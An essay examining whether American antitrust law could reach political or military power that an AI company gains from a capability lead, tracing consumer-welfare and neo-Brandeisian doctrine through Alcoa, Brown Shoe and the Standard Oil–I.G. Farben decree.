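# Whether Competition Law Can Reach Political and Military Power Gained from AI

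## Two views of what competition law is for

Competition law is the body of law against cartels, monopolisation and mergers that harm competition. It ordinarily deals with economic problems, such as sellers fixing prices or a dominant firm shutting out its rivals. Americans call it antitrust, after the industrial combinations known as trusts that Congress set out to curb in the late nineteenth century.

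Large companies can also hold political and military power. A company has political power when it can shape what governments decide or what citizens believe, or can escape public control. It has military power when it controls a capability, such as advanced hacking, that works as force or that armed forces depend on. A company far enough ahead of its rivals in artificial intelligence might gain both while its prices fall and its products improve. Whether an enforcer could then use competition law against it depends partly on what the law is for, which lawyers and economists have argued about for decades, and partly on what the enforcer has to prove in court.

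### The American statutes and their enforcers

Most American competition law comes from three federal statutes: the Sherman Act of 1890, and the Clayton Act and the Federal Trade Commission Act of 1914. The last of these created the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The FTC explains in its public guide that the statutes prohibit unlawful mergers and practices in general terms and leave the courts to decide which ones are unlawful.

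Section 1 of the Sherman Act covers agreements "in restraint of trade". Nearly every contract restrains trade a little, so the Supreme Court decided that only unreasonable restraints break the law. Plain agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide markets or rig bids are unlawful without further inquiry. For most other agreements, courts look at the effects.

Section 2 covers monopolisation and can apply to a company acting alone. The enforcer has to show that the company has monopoly power, which is the power to raise prices or exclude rivals in a defined market. Because being a monopolist is not itself an offence, the enforcer also has to show that the company got or kept that power through exclusionary conduct, which means keeping rivals out by something other than a better product or a lower price.

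Section 7 of the Clayton Act prohibits any merger or acquisition that "may" substantially reduce competition or tend to produce a monopoly. The word "may" allows enforcers to act on predicted harm to competition. Since 1976, companies planning large deals have had to notify the government beforehand. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans "unfair methods of competition", which covers everything the Sherman Act prohibits and some other practices that harm competition but do not fit the older categories.

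The FTC and the Antitrust Division of the Department of Justice share federal enforcement. Only the Justice Department can obtain criminal penalties, and only the FTC can bring cases under the FTC Act. State attorneys general can also sue under federal law on behalf of their residents. Private businesses and individuals, who according to the FTC bring most antitrust suits, can claim three times their losses under the Sherman and Clayton Acts. So even if a company won the federal government's support, others could still sue it, though they would have to prove the same things.

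### The consumer welfare standard

Since the late 1970s, American courts have mostly judged harm to competition by its effect on buyers. Under this consumer welfare standard, conduct is unlawful only if it harms buyers or other trading partners through price, output, quality or innovation. Robert Bork, a law professor and later a judge, argued in a 1966 article and in his book *The Antitrust Paradox* (1978) that Congress had meant the Sherman Act to serve only consumer welfare. The Supreme Court adopted his phrase in 1979. In 2007 a bipartisan commission reported to Congress that courts, agencies and practitioners agreed on consumer welfare as the "unifying goal" of the law. *The End of Antitrust History Revisited*, by the legal scholar Lina Khan, describes that moment as a high-water mark.

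Economists put this into a sum. Erik Hovenkamp, in *Economics or Populism?* (2026), gives the usual definition:

consumer surplus = valuation − price

A buyer's valuation is the most they would pay for the product. Consumer welfare is the total surplus of all buyers in the market, and anyone who does not buy counts as zero.

A monthly subscription costs $20. It is worth $50 to one buyer and $30 to another, so their surpluses are $30 and $10. The seller's rivals then disappear, and the seller raises the price to $35. The first buyer's surplus falls to $15, and the second buyer cancels. Their combined surplus has fallen by $25, from $40 to $15. The seller collects $15 of that from the first buyer, and nobody gets the other $10.

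The same sum registers changes that leave the price alone, as the figures for the first buyer show:

| What happens | Most the buyer would pay | Price | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals are present | $50 | $20 | $30 |
| Rivals vanish and the price rises | $50 | $35 | $15 |
| Rivals vanish and the service gets worse | $35 | $20 | $15 |
| A rival survives and forces an improvement | $60 | $20 | $40 |
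| The seller uses its position to sway an election | $50 | $20 | $30 |

Quality and innovation therefore count, and courts have accepted this. *Antitrust in the Digital Age*, published in American Affairs, quotes the federal appeals court in Washington, which recognised harm from "decreased product quality and reduced innovation" in its ruling on the merger of AT&T and Time Warner. Such harm is hard to prove, because courts seldom try to calculate surplus and instead infer it from prices and output, which are easier to observe. The article favours the standard but concedes that judges too often treat price as the main sign of harm.

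The last row of the table is the relevant one here. A seller can tilt an election, or an army can come to depend on its product, without any change in the price or in how much buyers value the product. A subscriber who disliked the seller's politics might value the service less, and the sum would include that loss, but not the damage to voters who never subscribed. An army that buys the product counts as a buyer, so the sum would include the harm from a higher price or a worse product, but not the seller's power over the army. Hovenkamp openly accepts these omissions because he thinks other laws should police political activity. In his example, breaking up the companies of an eccentric billionaire who meddles in politics might benefit society, but the standard would not count that benefit.

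The "consumer" in the standard's name is a misnomer, since the same analysis protects workers and suppliers when the defendant is the buyer. A loss of surplus is also not enough for liability. If the rivals in the example vanished because their products were worse, the seller can charge $35 without breaking the law. Hovenkamp calls the standard a diagnostic tool, meaning that an enforcer must first identify something that restrains competition and then use its effect on buyers to determine whether it is unlawful.

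Some economists reject consumer surplus altogether as a measure of welfare. Glick and Bush, in *The Chicago School, the Post-Chicago School, and the New Brandeisian School*, argue that modern welfare economics has moved well away from it. They repeat the legal scholar Barak Orbach's point that cheaper cigarettes raise consumer surplus but probably do not make smokers better off. This is a fair objection to the word "welfare", but a weaker one to using the consumer welfare standard in court, because judges still need something to examine and can at least see the price of a subscription.

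### The neo-Brandeisian view

The main opposing school is named after Louis Brandeis, a Supreme Court justice from 1916 to 1939 who thought concentrated private power endangered self-government. His modern followers, called neo-Brandeisians or antimonopolists, think competition law should check such power for that reason as well as for its effect on prices.

Teachout and Khan (2014) gave an early statement of this view in *Market Structure and Political Law*. They argue that large companies set policy, regulate markets, and tax, which are things we normally associate with governments. They add a looser category, "dominance", for the remaining political effects. Bank of America and Exxon, they write, govern people's lives in a way that a local ice cream shop does not. If that is political power, lawmakers have a wider range of legal tools to consider when deciding how to treat such companies.

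Khan turned the idea into an argument about doctrine in *Amazon's Antitrust Paradox* (2017), which she wrote as a law student. Part of her case works even for a reader who cares only about consumers. Courts that wait for higher prices or lower output step in only after a company has gained the power to distort the market, when competition is hardest to restore. She also argues from history that Congress passed the statutes to protect people as workers, producers, entrepreneurs and citizens as well as consumers, and that it feared what concentrated wealth would do to government. She proposes examining the structure of a market and the process of competition instead of outcomes. The factors she lists are barriers to entry, conflicts of interest, gatekeepers and bottlenecks, control over data, and bargaining power.

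A year later, in *The New Brandeis Movement*, Khan (2018) argued that dominant companies turn private power into political power by lobbying, financing elections, placing their people in government, funding research, and becoming too important to the economy for officials to let them fail. The favourable policies they obtain then entrench them further, on her account. She also made two disclaimers that critics tend to overlook. First, antimonopoly does not mean that "big is bad". Some industries, especially networks, tend towards monopoly, and she would have these publicly regulated rather than broken up. Second, antitrust law is only one of many tools, alongside the powers of bodies such as the Federal Communications Commission and the Department of Defense.

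Some in the movement go further. Jonathan Baker's *Finding Common Ground Among Antitrust Reformers* (2022) lists among the movement's distinctive positions that economic concentration is itself objectionable, whether or not a firm exercises market power and even where its scale brings large efficiencies. Zephyr Teachout, Khan's co-author in 2014, has proposed legal limits on company size. So "neo-Brandeisian" covers both people who want courts to look at competition differently and people who would act on size alone.

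Tim Wu, a Columbia law professor who wrote *The Curse of Bigness* (2018), mostly sides with those who want a different test. In Competition Policy International's *Hipster Antitrust* (2018), he answers the objection that competition law would be too vague to apply without the consumer welfare standard. He proposes a "protection of competition" test, under which a court would ask whether suspect conduct is part of the competitive process or an attempt to suppress or destroy competition, a question he takes from a 1918 Supreme Court decision. Wu compares the judge to a referee who calls fouls and does not try to decide what the score ought to be. He thinks this test is at least as predictable as an inquiry into welfare, which nobody can measure and which in practice leads to disputes between opposing economists. He may be right about the economists, but it is not always simple to tell suppression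 of competition from hard competition either, and that difficulty led courts to turn to economics.

In Europe, a similar concern came from a group of lawyers and economists at Freiburg, among them the jurist Franz Böhm, who developed what became known as ordoliberalism in the 1930s. Influenced by Germany's experience with cartels, they argued that the state should write and enforce rules that keep markets competitive, because private power can threaten freedom as much as public power can. Böhm later described competition as the greatest instrument in history for taking power away from people, and he helped to shape the German competition statute of 1957. On this view, competition itself disperses power, so enforcers who protect it serve a political end without having to weigh political aims in their decisions. Andreas Mundt, the president of the German cartel office, gave a version of this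 view in an interview published by Competition Policy International in 2018. He said that competition brings better and cheaper products but also prevents "the concentration of too much power in the hands of a few".

### Three places where a goal can enter the law

A goal such as limiting political power can be the reason for a statute, part of the liability test (what an enforcer must prove to win), or a factor in the remedy (what a court may order afterwards). Much of this argument conflates these roles, which a court would treat separately.

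A speed limit shows the difference between a law's purpose and the test for breaking it. Legislators set the limit to save lives, but a prosecutor has to prove only that the driver exceeded it. A driver who clearly endangers people at a lawful speed has not broken the limit, even though it was meant to prevent that danger. If a court convicts a speeding driver and takes away their licence, the ban covers every road, including those where nobody was ever in danger.

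Competition law works in much the same way. Members of Congress spoke of political dangers when they passed the antitrust statutes, and few historians of the subject defend Bork's account of their intentions. But this does not mean that an enforcer can win a case by proving political danger. Wu reports that Judge Douglas Ginsburg is willing to doubt that Congress meant consumer welfare to be the goal, yet objects to the alternatives because they left courts free to choose among conflicting values. That position is consistent, because a law passed for political reasons can still use an economic test.

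A structural remedy is an order that changes what a company owns, such as a break-up or a forced sale. It may disperse political influence along with market share, even if nobody mentioned politics at the trial. But a court can order one only after the enforcer has proved a violation, and it has to fit the order to that violation.

The two American schools differ less on liability than their rhetoric suggests. Wu's test and Khan's five factors are both about competition, and Khan says in *The New Brandeis Movement* that her school does not want antitrust law to pursue a different set of social goals. An enforcer using either test could intervene earlier, and with less evidence about prices, than one using the consumer welfare standard, but would still have to identify a market and show a threat to competition in it. Only the more radical proposals, such as a cap on size, would remove these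 requirements.

A legislature can also write a political goal into the test itself, usually through a public-interest test, which is a statutory power to judge a merger on grounds other than competition. Mundt gave the example of Germany, where a minister can clear a merger that the cartel office has prohibited if an overriding public interest justifies it. His other example was Britain, where the government can intervene over national security, media plurality or the stability of the financial system. He called such powers a political safety valve and wanted ministers, not competition authorities, to use them. The United States has no general equivalent in its antitrust statutes, though some of its industry regulators apply a public-interest standard to mergers.

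### The debate in 2026

Khan got to try her ideas when she chaired the FTC from 2021 to 2025. The agencies rewrote their merger guidelines and lowered the threshold for challenging a deal. But the FTC failed in court to stop Meta from buying Within, a maker of virtual-reality fitness software, and Microsoft from buying the games company Activision. A theory of corporate power could not replace evidence that a deal would harm competition, and according to American Affairs, the courts found too little of that evidence in both cases.

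In *The Legacy of Neo-Brandeisianism*, Auer and Radic conclude that the movement changed policy abroad more than it changed American case law. The European Union and Britain, for example, adopted special rules for large digital platforms. Takigawa and Radic (2026), in *How China Accidentally Made Consumer Welfare Cool Again*, reach a similar conclusion about the courts as of June 2026. All of them defend the consumer welfare standard, so this conclusion might be expected of them. But Glick and Bush, who want to abandon the standard, also write that the Chicago School won over the judiciary and that later economists have barely changed its views.

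Takigawa and Radic add a newer argument that rivalry with China may make politicians who want to stay ahead less willing to treat the size of firms as a problem. The rivalry has made innovation and scale matters of national strategy, and America's advantages in AI depend partly on very large firms. But it could also have the opposite effect, since a company's strategic importance is also a reason to worry about who controls it.

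Suspicion of big companies is no longer confined to the left. Takigawa and Radic note that Vice President J.D. Vance has expressed sympathy with concerns about excessive concentration. They also cite reports that Senators Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and Chuck Grassley, a Republican, might reintroduce a bill that would restrict large technology platforms without requiring proof of harm to consumers. *A Tale of Two Populisms* (2025), a critique from the American Institute for Economic Research, a free-market think tank, treats national conservatives as a second populist camp in antitrust alongside the neo-Brandeisians. Political support for a broader law is therefore wider than it was when Khan wrote in 2017, but the liability test that courts apply has hardly changed.

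### From a lead in AI to power

A capability lead is how far one company's best AI system is ahead of its nearest rival's, measured in ability or in months. Most such leads are only commercial advantages, but a lead in influencing voters or attacking computer networks also gives a company political or military power. By 2026 there was evidence that AI systems could do both.

*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers from the UK government's AI Security Institute and Oxford, found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. A company with the most persuasive system could use it for its own causes or choose which campaigns might have it. Persuading people without their noticing looks harder. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little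 effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), a chatbot argued covertly against people's opinions on an economic policy for eight weeks and shifted those opinions by the equivalent of one percentage point, compared with 21 for a single openly persuasive conversation.

In April 2026 Anthropic, a private company and one of the leading American AI developers, held back its new model Claude Mythos Preview from general release, citing a leap in its ability to hack. Anthropic chose which organisations could use the model to find and repair flaws in their software, and the rest had to wait. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, though the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. The seven-month figure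 does not measure Anthropic's lead over its nearest rival. In June Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

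## Alcoa, the 1950 merger law and their political aims

American lawyers who want competition law to check political power rely mostly on old authorities: Senator John Sherman's arguments for the Sherman Act of 1890, the 1945 judgment against Alcoa, the country's only producer of new aluminium, and Congress's 1950 merger law. The legislators and judges behind them gave openly political reasons for acting against large companies, but the government still had to prove facts about a market.

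### Sherman's kings of trade

Sherman, a Republican from Ohio, explained his bill to the Senate on 21 March 1890, in a speech printed in the Congressional Record. The bill was aimed at trusts, in which the owners of competing companies put them all under a few managers, and often under one man. Sherman said that such power in one man's hands was "a kingly prerogative, inconsistent with our form of government". He argued that since Americans would not endure a king as a political power, they should not endure one over the necessaries of life.

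One of his examples concerned Standard Oil and a rival refiner, George Rice, who depended on the same Ohio railroad. Standard Oil threatened to build a pipeline and withdraw its business. The railroad's manager then agreed to charge Standard Oil 10 cents a barrel and Rice 35 cents, and to give Standard Oil 25 cents of what Rice paid, in effect making Rice pay a tax to his competitor.

Sherman also put on record an 1889 Michigan ruling about the Diamond Match Company. The company had absorbed or bought 31 match factories, nearly all of those in the country, and closed all but about 13. Michigan's chief justice doubted that free government could last long where corporations accumulated so much money. Another judge added that lowering the price of matches was no defense, because the company could raise it whenever it liked.

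Sherman's speech gives neo-Brandeisians strong support because he had a political reason to fear monopoly, but he described monopoly itself in economic terms. He praised corporations for cutting the cost of production and promised that his bill would not touch combinations that left competition free. If a corporation gained undue influence in one state, he expected competitors from other states and from abroad to check it. His "autocrat of trade" was a man "with power to prevent competition and to fix the price of any commodity".

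The Senate's Judiciary Committee then rewrote the bill. The Act that Congress passed prohibits restraints of trade and monopolisation, and contains nothing about kings or free government. Its drafters borrowed "restraint of trade" from the common law, the rules that judges had built up case by case. The Supreme Court explained in *Apex Hosiery v. Leader* (1940) that legislators adopted this concept to protect the public from the commercial power of the trusts. That passage was quoted at trial in *United States v. Aluminum Co. of America* (1941) in the Southern District of New York.

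*Apex* itself shows how much that choice of words mattered. Strikers had seized a Philadelphia stocking factory by force and stopped it from shipping its goods. Other laws dealt with the violence, but the Supreme Court held that the strikers had not broken the Sherman Act, because they had not restrained competition in the market for stockings.

### Judge Hand and the aluminium monopoly

Judge Learned Hand quoted Sherman's words about kings in *United States v. Aluminum Co. of America* (1945), usually called *Alcoa*. The government had sued the company in 1937 and asked the court to break it up. The trial judge dismissed the case after more than 40,000 pages of testimony. The Supreme Court could not find six justices qualified to hear the appeal, so it referred the case to the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York where Hand sat.

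Hand had to decide first whether Alcoa had a monopoly at all. It was the only American company making new aluminium ingot, but it faced imports and recycled metal, and it turned much of its ingot into finished goods itself. Its share depended on what one counted:

| Recycled metal | Ingot that Alcoa used itself | Alcoa's share | Hand's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted | Left out | About 33% | Not a monopoly |
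| Counted | Counted | About 64% | Doubtful |
| Left out | Counted | Over 90% | A monopoly |

He chose the last method. Ingot that Alcoa used itself still reduced the demand for ingot from other suppliers. Alcoa had also made nearly all the metal that was later recycled, and could allow for its return to the market when deciding how much to produce.

Alcoa answered that it had earned only about ten per cent a year on its capital. Hand agreed that this was not extortionate but called the point irrelevant and turned to the Act's wider purposes. He wrote that Congress might prefer a system of small producers to one in which most people take direction from a few, because of its "indirect social or moral effect". He thought Congress had wanted to end huge concentrations of capital because of "the helplessness of the individual before them". He added that people had always assumed one purpose of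 the antitrust laws was to preserve small competing units "for its own sake and in spite of possible cost".

Hand did not treat size alone as unlawful, because a company might have a monopoly "thrust upon it". A market might be too small to support two plants, or one competitor might outlast the others through "superior skill, foresight and industry". He wrote that the law must not punish a competitor for winning. He therefore also had to ask how Alcoa had kept its position.

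Patents had protected Alcoa until 1909, and unlawful agreements had helped it until 1912. Without either, it grew between 1912 and 1934 from two ingot plants to five, and from under 42 million pounds of metal a year to about 327 million, while nobody else in the United States produced any. Hand saw that growth as exclusion because Alcoa kept adding capacity before a newcomer could enter the market. He did not require proof that Alcoa meant to harm anyone, and he was willing to assume that it had behaved honourably since 1912. He rejected the charge that it had bought up ore and water power to keep them from rivals, because the trial judge had believed the company's officers.

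Hand's social and moral remarks therefore helped him dismiss Alcoa's defence that its profits were modest, and they fit his broad view of what counted as exclusion. But his ruling still rested on Alcoa's market share and conduct. If he had accepted the 33 per cent figure for its share, Alcoa would have won on the monopoly charge, however many people depended on it.

*Learned Hand, Alcoa, and the Reluctant Application of the Sherman Act* opens with a 1914 letter in which Hand told a friend that he had never believed in trust-busting. This makes his account of what Congress wanted more credible, since he was not describing his own preferences.

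Hand was also cautious about the remedy. He declined to order dissolution, which he wrote "is not a penalty but a remedy". During the war the government had built aluminium plants and leased them to Alcoa. By 1944 those plants were producing about 1,293 million pounds a year, compared with 828 million from Alcoa's own plants and 202 million from two new private rivals. Congress had told officials to dispose of surplus plants in ways that discouraged monopoly, and Hand wanted to see the result before anyone broke up an efficient company.

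The government created much of the new competition by selling plants it already owned to Reynolds and Kaiser, which became serious rivals to Alcoa. The most famous statement of social aims in American competition law did not lead to a break-up, because when the question of remedy returned in the Southern District of New York's *United States v. Aluminum Co. of America* (1950), the judge refused to split Alcoa. He did make its main shareholders choose between their stakes in Alcoa and in its Canadian sister company.

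### The merger law of 1950

The Supreme Court endorsed Hand's reasoning in 1946, in a case against the large tobacco companies. By then Congress was worried about mergers. The Clayton Act of 1914 had restricted purchases of a competitor's shares but not of its factories and other assets, so a company could avoid the law by buying those instead. Between 1943 and 1949, members introduced sixteen bills to change this section of the Act.

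Representative Emanuel Celler and Senator Estes Kefauver, who sponsored the successful bill, had political aims beyond closing a loophole. In 1949, while the Allies were dismantling Germany's cartels, Celler read to the House from a report on German industry that blamed industrial monopolies for bringing Hitler to power. Kefauver warned the Senate in 1950 that people who lose control of their economic welfare also lose control of their political future. In other countries, he said, economic concentration had gone so far that the state took over, and the result was fascism, socialism or communism. According to Khan's review of *The Curse of Bigness*, Tim Wu argues in the book that the post-war antitrust campaign drew its real political support from fear of the German example.

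None of these political concerns went into the text of the Celler–Kefauver Act. The Act extended the law to purchases of assets. It also removed a phrase about competition between the two merging companies, so that the law could reach a manufacturer buying a retailer, or a merger of companies in unrelated trades. The test was still a merger's likely effect on competition in some line of commerce and some section of the country, so judges would have to study markets, even though Kefauver had warned of dictatorship.

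The U.S. Supreme Court first interpreted the 1950 law's wording in detail in *Brown Shoe Co. v. United States* (1962). Brown, a large shoe manufacturer that also controlled shops, had bought the Kinney chain. The two together sold more than 57 per cent of women's shoes in Dodge City, Kansas, but their combined share was much lower in most places. It was above five per cent in 118 cities for at least one of men's, women's and children's shoes. The merger gave Brown control of about 7.2 per cent of shoe shops nationally.

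Chief Justice Earl Warren found that fear of a "rising tide" of economic concentration had dominated the debates in Congress. Legislators had also worried about small business and local control of industry. Defenders of the consumer welfare standard still quote Warren's statement that the Act protects competition, not competitors. But he added that Congress had accepted that decentralisation might sometimes raise costs and prices, and that courts had to respect that choice. He even held it against the merger that a chain tied to a manufacturer could sell its own brands for less than independent shops could. The Court upheld an order that Brown give up Kinney completely.

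Politics influenced the liability test more here than in *Alcoa*. Warren used Congress's aims to decide how little harm to competition was enough for liability, and he treated a five per cent share as worrying because other chains might follow. The U.S. Supreme Court majority went further in *Von's Grocery* (1966), prohibiting a merger of two Los Angeles grocery chains that together had about 7.5 per cent of local sales, and again relied on the sponsors' fear for the small businessman.

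Neither decision relied on the danger of dictatorship. Warren cited remarks by Celler and Kefauver in a footnote, as evidence that Congress cared about small firms and local control. But he still defined the products and cities in which the two companies competed, and predicted what would happen there. A judge who thought Brown's owners endangered democracy but found no likely effect on the sale of shoes would have had no ground for stopping the merger.

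### Bork and the turn to economics

Robert Bork had to explain away much of this history when he argued for consumer welfare in *Legislative Intent and the Policy of the Sherman Act* (1966). He pointed out that Sherman's bill condemned combinations tending "to advance the cost to the consumer", and that Sherman approved of companies that grew by being efficient. Bork reasoned that if Congress had wanted judges to sacrifice consumers to protect small producers, somebody should have said so. Sherman's passage about kings is less of a problem for Bork's argument than it first appears, because the power it describes includes the power to fix prices.

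The economic climate helped him. *Why the Consumer Welfare Standard Should Remain the Bedrock of Antitrust Policy* (Kennedy, 2018) attributes the change to slow growth and foreign competition in the 1970s, Bork's 1978 book, and the officials and judges Ronald Reagan appointed after 1980. *Time for a New Sherman Act?* (Rooney and Fleming, 2022) likewise describes a decade of stagflation and energy shortages in which many Americans lost faith in regulation. It also notes that suspicion of size had only ever been part of the antitrust tradition. President William Howard Taft, for example, told Congress in 1911 that "mere size is no sin against the law".

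The Supreme Court had begun to favor economic analysis before it cited Bork's phrase. In *Continental T.V. v. GTE Sylvania* (1977), a case about limits that a television maker placed on its dealers, Justice Lewis Powell wrote that courts should judge such limits by their economic effects. He acknowledged in a footnote that competitive economies have social and political advantages, but wrote that a policy that ignored market considerations would lack "any objective benchmarks".

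The phrase "consumer welfare prescription", which later courts used to exclude other goals from antitrust law, comes from *Reiter v. Sonotone* (1979). Kathleen Reiter had bought hearing aids and sued the manufacturers, alleging that they had fixed prices. They replied that only businesses could claim damages under the Clayton Act, because an ordinary shopper who overpays has not been injured in her "business or property". The Court ruled for Reiter, which allowed consumers to sue as well. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that the debates of 1890 suggested Congress had designed the Sherman Act as a "consumer welfare prescription", and cited Bork's book. Nobody had asked the justices whether the Act might also serve political ends, and they did not discuss it.

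Bork used "consumer welfare" to mean the total wealth of buyers and sellers together, as Kennedy explains. In the earlier subscription example, he would have objected only to the $10 that nobody got, because the other $15 had just moved from buyers to the seller. Most people who now defend a consumer welfare standard would count the full $25 as harm.

Later decisions settled the matter in practice. Economic aims did not always favour the defendant, since the Supreme Court quoted *Reiter* in 1984 when it struck down limits that American universities had placed on televised football. But they did favour the defendant in *Brooke Group* (1993), where the Court held that a company complaining of a rival's low prices must show that the prices were below cost and that the rival could later recover its losses by charging more. Sherman had complained of trusts that cut prices in one district to destroy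 a competitor, and the ruling made it much harder for such a competitor to win in court.

Frank Easterbrook, a law professor who later became a judge, gave courts another reason for restraint. He argued in 1984 that wrongly condemning a useful practice does more damage than wrongly allowing a harmful one, because a mistaken precedent binds every industry until a court overrules it, whereas monopoly prices tend to attract new competitors. Lambert, in *The Limits of Antitrust in the 21st Century*, finds that this concern underlies most of the Supreme Court's recent antitrust decisions, although he thinks Easterbrook's comparison of the two errors needs some adjustment. Easterbrook's argument applies poorly to political power, because a company that can shape legislation may be able to keep out the competitors who are supposed to correct a court's mistake in allowing a harmful practice.

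### Pitofsky's objection and the historians' replies

Robert Pitofsky, then a member of the FTC and later its chairman, objected to the new approach as it was taking hold. In *The Political Content of Antitrust* (1979), he called it bad history, bad policy and bad law to exclude certain political values from antitrust. He feared concentrated economic power would breed antidemocratic pressures, and he wanted to limit how far the private decisions of a few people could control everyone else's welfare. Like Kefauver, he also worried that an economy dominated by giant corporations would force the state to intervene more.

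But Pitofsky held that these values should not outweigh significant long-term economies of scale, and he saw no useful role for protecting small businesses from competition. He thus gave up much of what had motivated the Court in *Brown Shoe* and kept the fear for democracy that Warren had left in the background. His version is easier to defend than Warren's but weaker, because a company whose lead comes from the scale of its computing and research could invoke his exception for efficiency.

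Historians and legal scholars reexamined the record. Robert Lande, a law professor, argued in 1982 that legislators were angry about overcharging itself because they thought monopolists were taking money that belonged to consumers. In the example, that money is the $15 Bork would have ignored. David Millon argued in 1988 that the Act grew out of an older republican belief that liberty depends on keeping economic power dispersed. According to Kennedy, the legal scholar Carl Bogus goes further, arguing that Congress wanted to protect small businesses even if that meant higher prices and lower output.

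Prices in the 1880s also count against Bork's reading of the Sherman Act. The economist Thomas DiLorenzo reported in 1985 that output in the industries accused of monopoly had mostly grown faster than the rest of the economy during that decade, while their prices fell. He suspected that Congress was protecting less efficient firms. Whatever its motive, a Congress concerned only with cheaper goods would have had little reason for alarm. The words about the cost to the consumer that Bork favoured also came from Sherman's draft, and the Judiciary Committee left them out.

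These replies seriously weaken Bork's account of why Congress acted, but they give less support to the claim that Congress told judges to weigh political danger in deciding a case. Wu, who sides with the critics, calls the search for the Act's true original meaning an "impossible task". Khan finds this perplexing because Wu's book relies so heavily on the debates of 1890. Wu's doubt is reasonable, because members of Congress had several fears at once and left the courts to work out what counted as a restraint of trade.

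### Could a court bring the old cases back?

The Supreme Court has never fully overruled *Alcoa* or *Brown Shoe*, and government lawyers still cite both. But the parts a neo-Brandeisian would most like to use have gradually lost force. In 1980 the FTC dismissed a complaint against du Pont for expanding its capacity to make titanium dioxide, a white pigment, ahead of demand. Hand had condemned Alcoa for something very similar, but the commissioners thought du Pont was exploiting a real cost advantage.

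Merger law has also become more lenient since *Brown Shoe*. In *General Dynamics* (1974), the Supreme Court allowed a merger of coal producers despite their high market shares, because one of them had already committed most of its reserves and could not compete strongly for new business. The 2023 federal merger guidelines, issued while Khan chaired the FTC, cite *Brown Shoe* repeatedly. But they presume harm only in highly concentrated markets or where the merged company would have more than 30 per cent of the market, far above the five per cent that worried Warren.

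If a court restored both decisions in full, the law would change considerably. An enforcer could ignore a monopolist's low profits, treat rapidly building capacity as exclusion, and stop mergers between fairly small companies. But a company with a third of its market would still not be a monopolist under Hand's figures, even if it could swing elections. And merger law would not reach a company that had built its position through its own research. The U.S. Supreme Court remarked in *Brown Shoe* that internal growth is more likely than a merger to bring new investment, jobs and output.

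A plaintiff who wanted more than this would have to rely on the speeches, and the present Supreme Court gives such speeches little weight. Most of its justices are textualists, who ask what a statute's words meant to an ordinary reader when Congress enacted them. A textualist would treat Sherman's remarks about kings as one senator's opinion. A judgment that punished a company for its political activity would also face constitutional objections.

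Textualism also weakens Bork's argument, because he built it from the same debates and the phrase "consumer welfare" appears nowhere in the Sherman Act. In *Antitrust Antitextualism* (2021), the law professor Daniel Crane argues that courts have repeatedly read the antitrust statutes more narrowly than their words allow, nearly always to the benefit of large companies. If he is right, a textualist might enforce the ban on monopolising more strictly than today's courts do, but would still have to show a monopoly, because the statute's words concern trade and commerce.

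The justices also have some freedom to change the rules without Congress, because they read the Sherman Act as letting courts develop the law case by case. In *Leegin* (2007), they abandoned a 96-year-old ban on agreements that set minimum retail prices, largely because economists had persuaded them that such agreements could help consumers. New evidence about how dominant companies shut out competitors could lead them to make the rules stricter. Evidence that a company had become too powerful for a democracy could have that effect only if the Court also changed its view of what the Act requires an enforcer to prove.

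## I.G. Farben and the zaibatsu, broken up to limit military power

By the time Celler and Kefauver warned Congress about German monopolies, American officials had spent several years breaking up such companies. They started in 1942 with a Sherman Act case against Standard Oil of New Jersey over its cartel with the German chemical company I.G. Farben. After the war, the Allies broke up I.G. Farben, and the Americans dissolved Japan's zaibatsu, the family-controlled conglomerates that had dominated the country's industry. Military power was a main reason for all three actions, but only the Standard Oil case relied on ordinary competition law.

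### Standard Oil's bargain with I.G. Farben

Germany's largest chemical companies merged to form I.G. Farben in 1925. The new company could make petrol from coal, which worried Standard Oil, the biggest survivor of the old oil trust. In 1929 Standard gave I.G. more than $35 million in stock and cash for most of the rights to its oil patents outside Germany. The two companies put these rights into a joint American company, Standard-I.G., in which Standard held 800 shares and I.G. 200. A year later they set up a second joint company, Jasco, with equal ownership, to experiment with processes that started from oil or natural gas. The federal judge Wyzanski (1945) set out these terms in *Standard Oil Co. v. Markham*, when Standard sued to recover patents that the government had seized.

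A Standard official described the bargain as one in which I.G. would stay out of oil and Standard would stay out of chemicals. In *How Will National Security Considerations Affect Antitrust Decisions in AI?*, O'Keefe quotes this remark and points out that competitors who divide up products this way break section 1 of the Sherman Act.

Synthetic rubber did not clearly belong to either Standard's field or I.G.'s, because it was a chemical that an oil company could make. Standard had a process for one kind, butyl, and I.G. had a process for another, buna. According to O'Keefe, Standard gave I.G. the rights to butyl and the technical knowledge in 1937, as their agreements required. Standard's officials repeatedly asked for the buna process in return, but the Nazi government knew how valuable rubber was in a war and refused to let I.G. explain the process.

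When war began in September 1939, executives of I.G. and Standard met at The Hague. I.G. started transferring patents to the joint companies so that the American government could not seize them as enemy property. The buna patents followed in December, without the technical knowledge needed to use them. Wyzanski later found that the memorandum from The Hague did not accurately record the agreement. Under the actual terms, I.G. kept the whole beneficial interest in the buna patents, and Standard was to hold I.G.'s half of Jasco for I.G. until the war ended or I.G. asked for it back.

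After Pearl Harbor, Japan cut the United States off from most of its natural rubber, which came from Southeast Asia. Thurman Arnold, the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, blamed Standard for the shortage before a Senate committee led by Harry Truman. Truman shouted "Treason!", according to Time's *U.S. At War*. But Preis (1942), a Trotskyist writer with no sympathy for the company, quotes Arnold as saying that Standard had not meant to help Germany and had only wanted a protected market without independent competitors.

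### The consent decree of 1942

Standard settled, and on 25 March 1942 the federal court in New Jersey entered a consent decree, a settlement that a court makes binding without a trial. The decree declared nearly all the arrangements between Standard and I.G. unlawful and ordered the American companies to end their relations with I.G. Standard had to transfer its interests in the patents to the two joint companies, which had to license them to anyone who applied. Licences were royalty-free during the war emergency, and afterwards the Attorney General and the court would supervise the charges. In the related criminal case, ten defendants paid fines of $5,000 each.

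Two companies that could have competed had agreed not to, and that was enough to break section 1. Arnold did not need to prove anything about rubber tyres for the army, and the law would have applied in the same way if the companies had been dividing the market for shoes. The military aim explains why the government brought the case when it did. It also shaped the remedy, since free licences were to last as long as the emergency.

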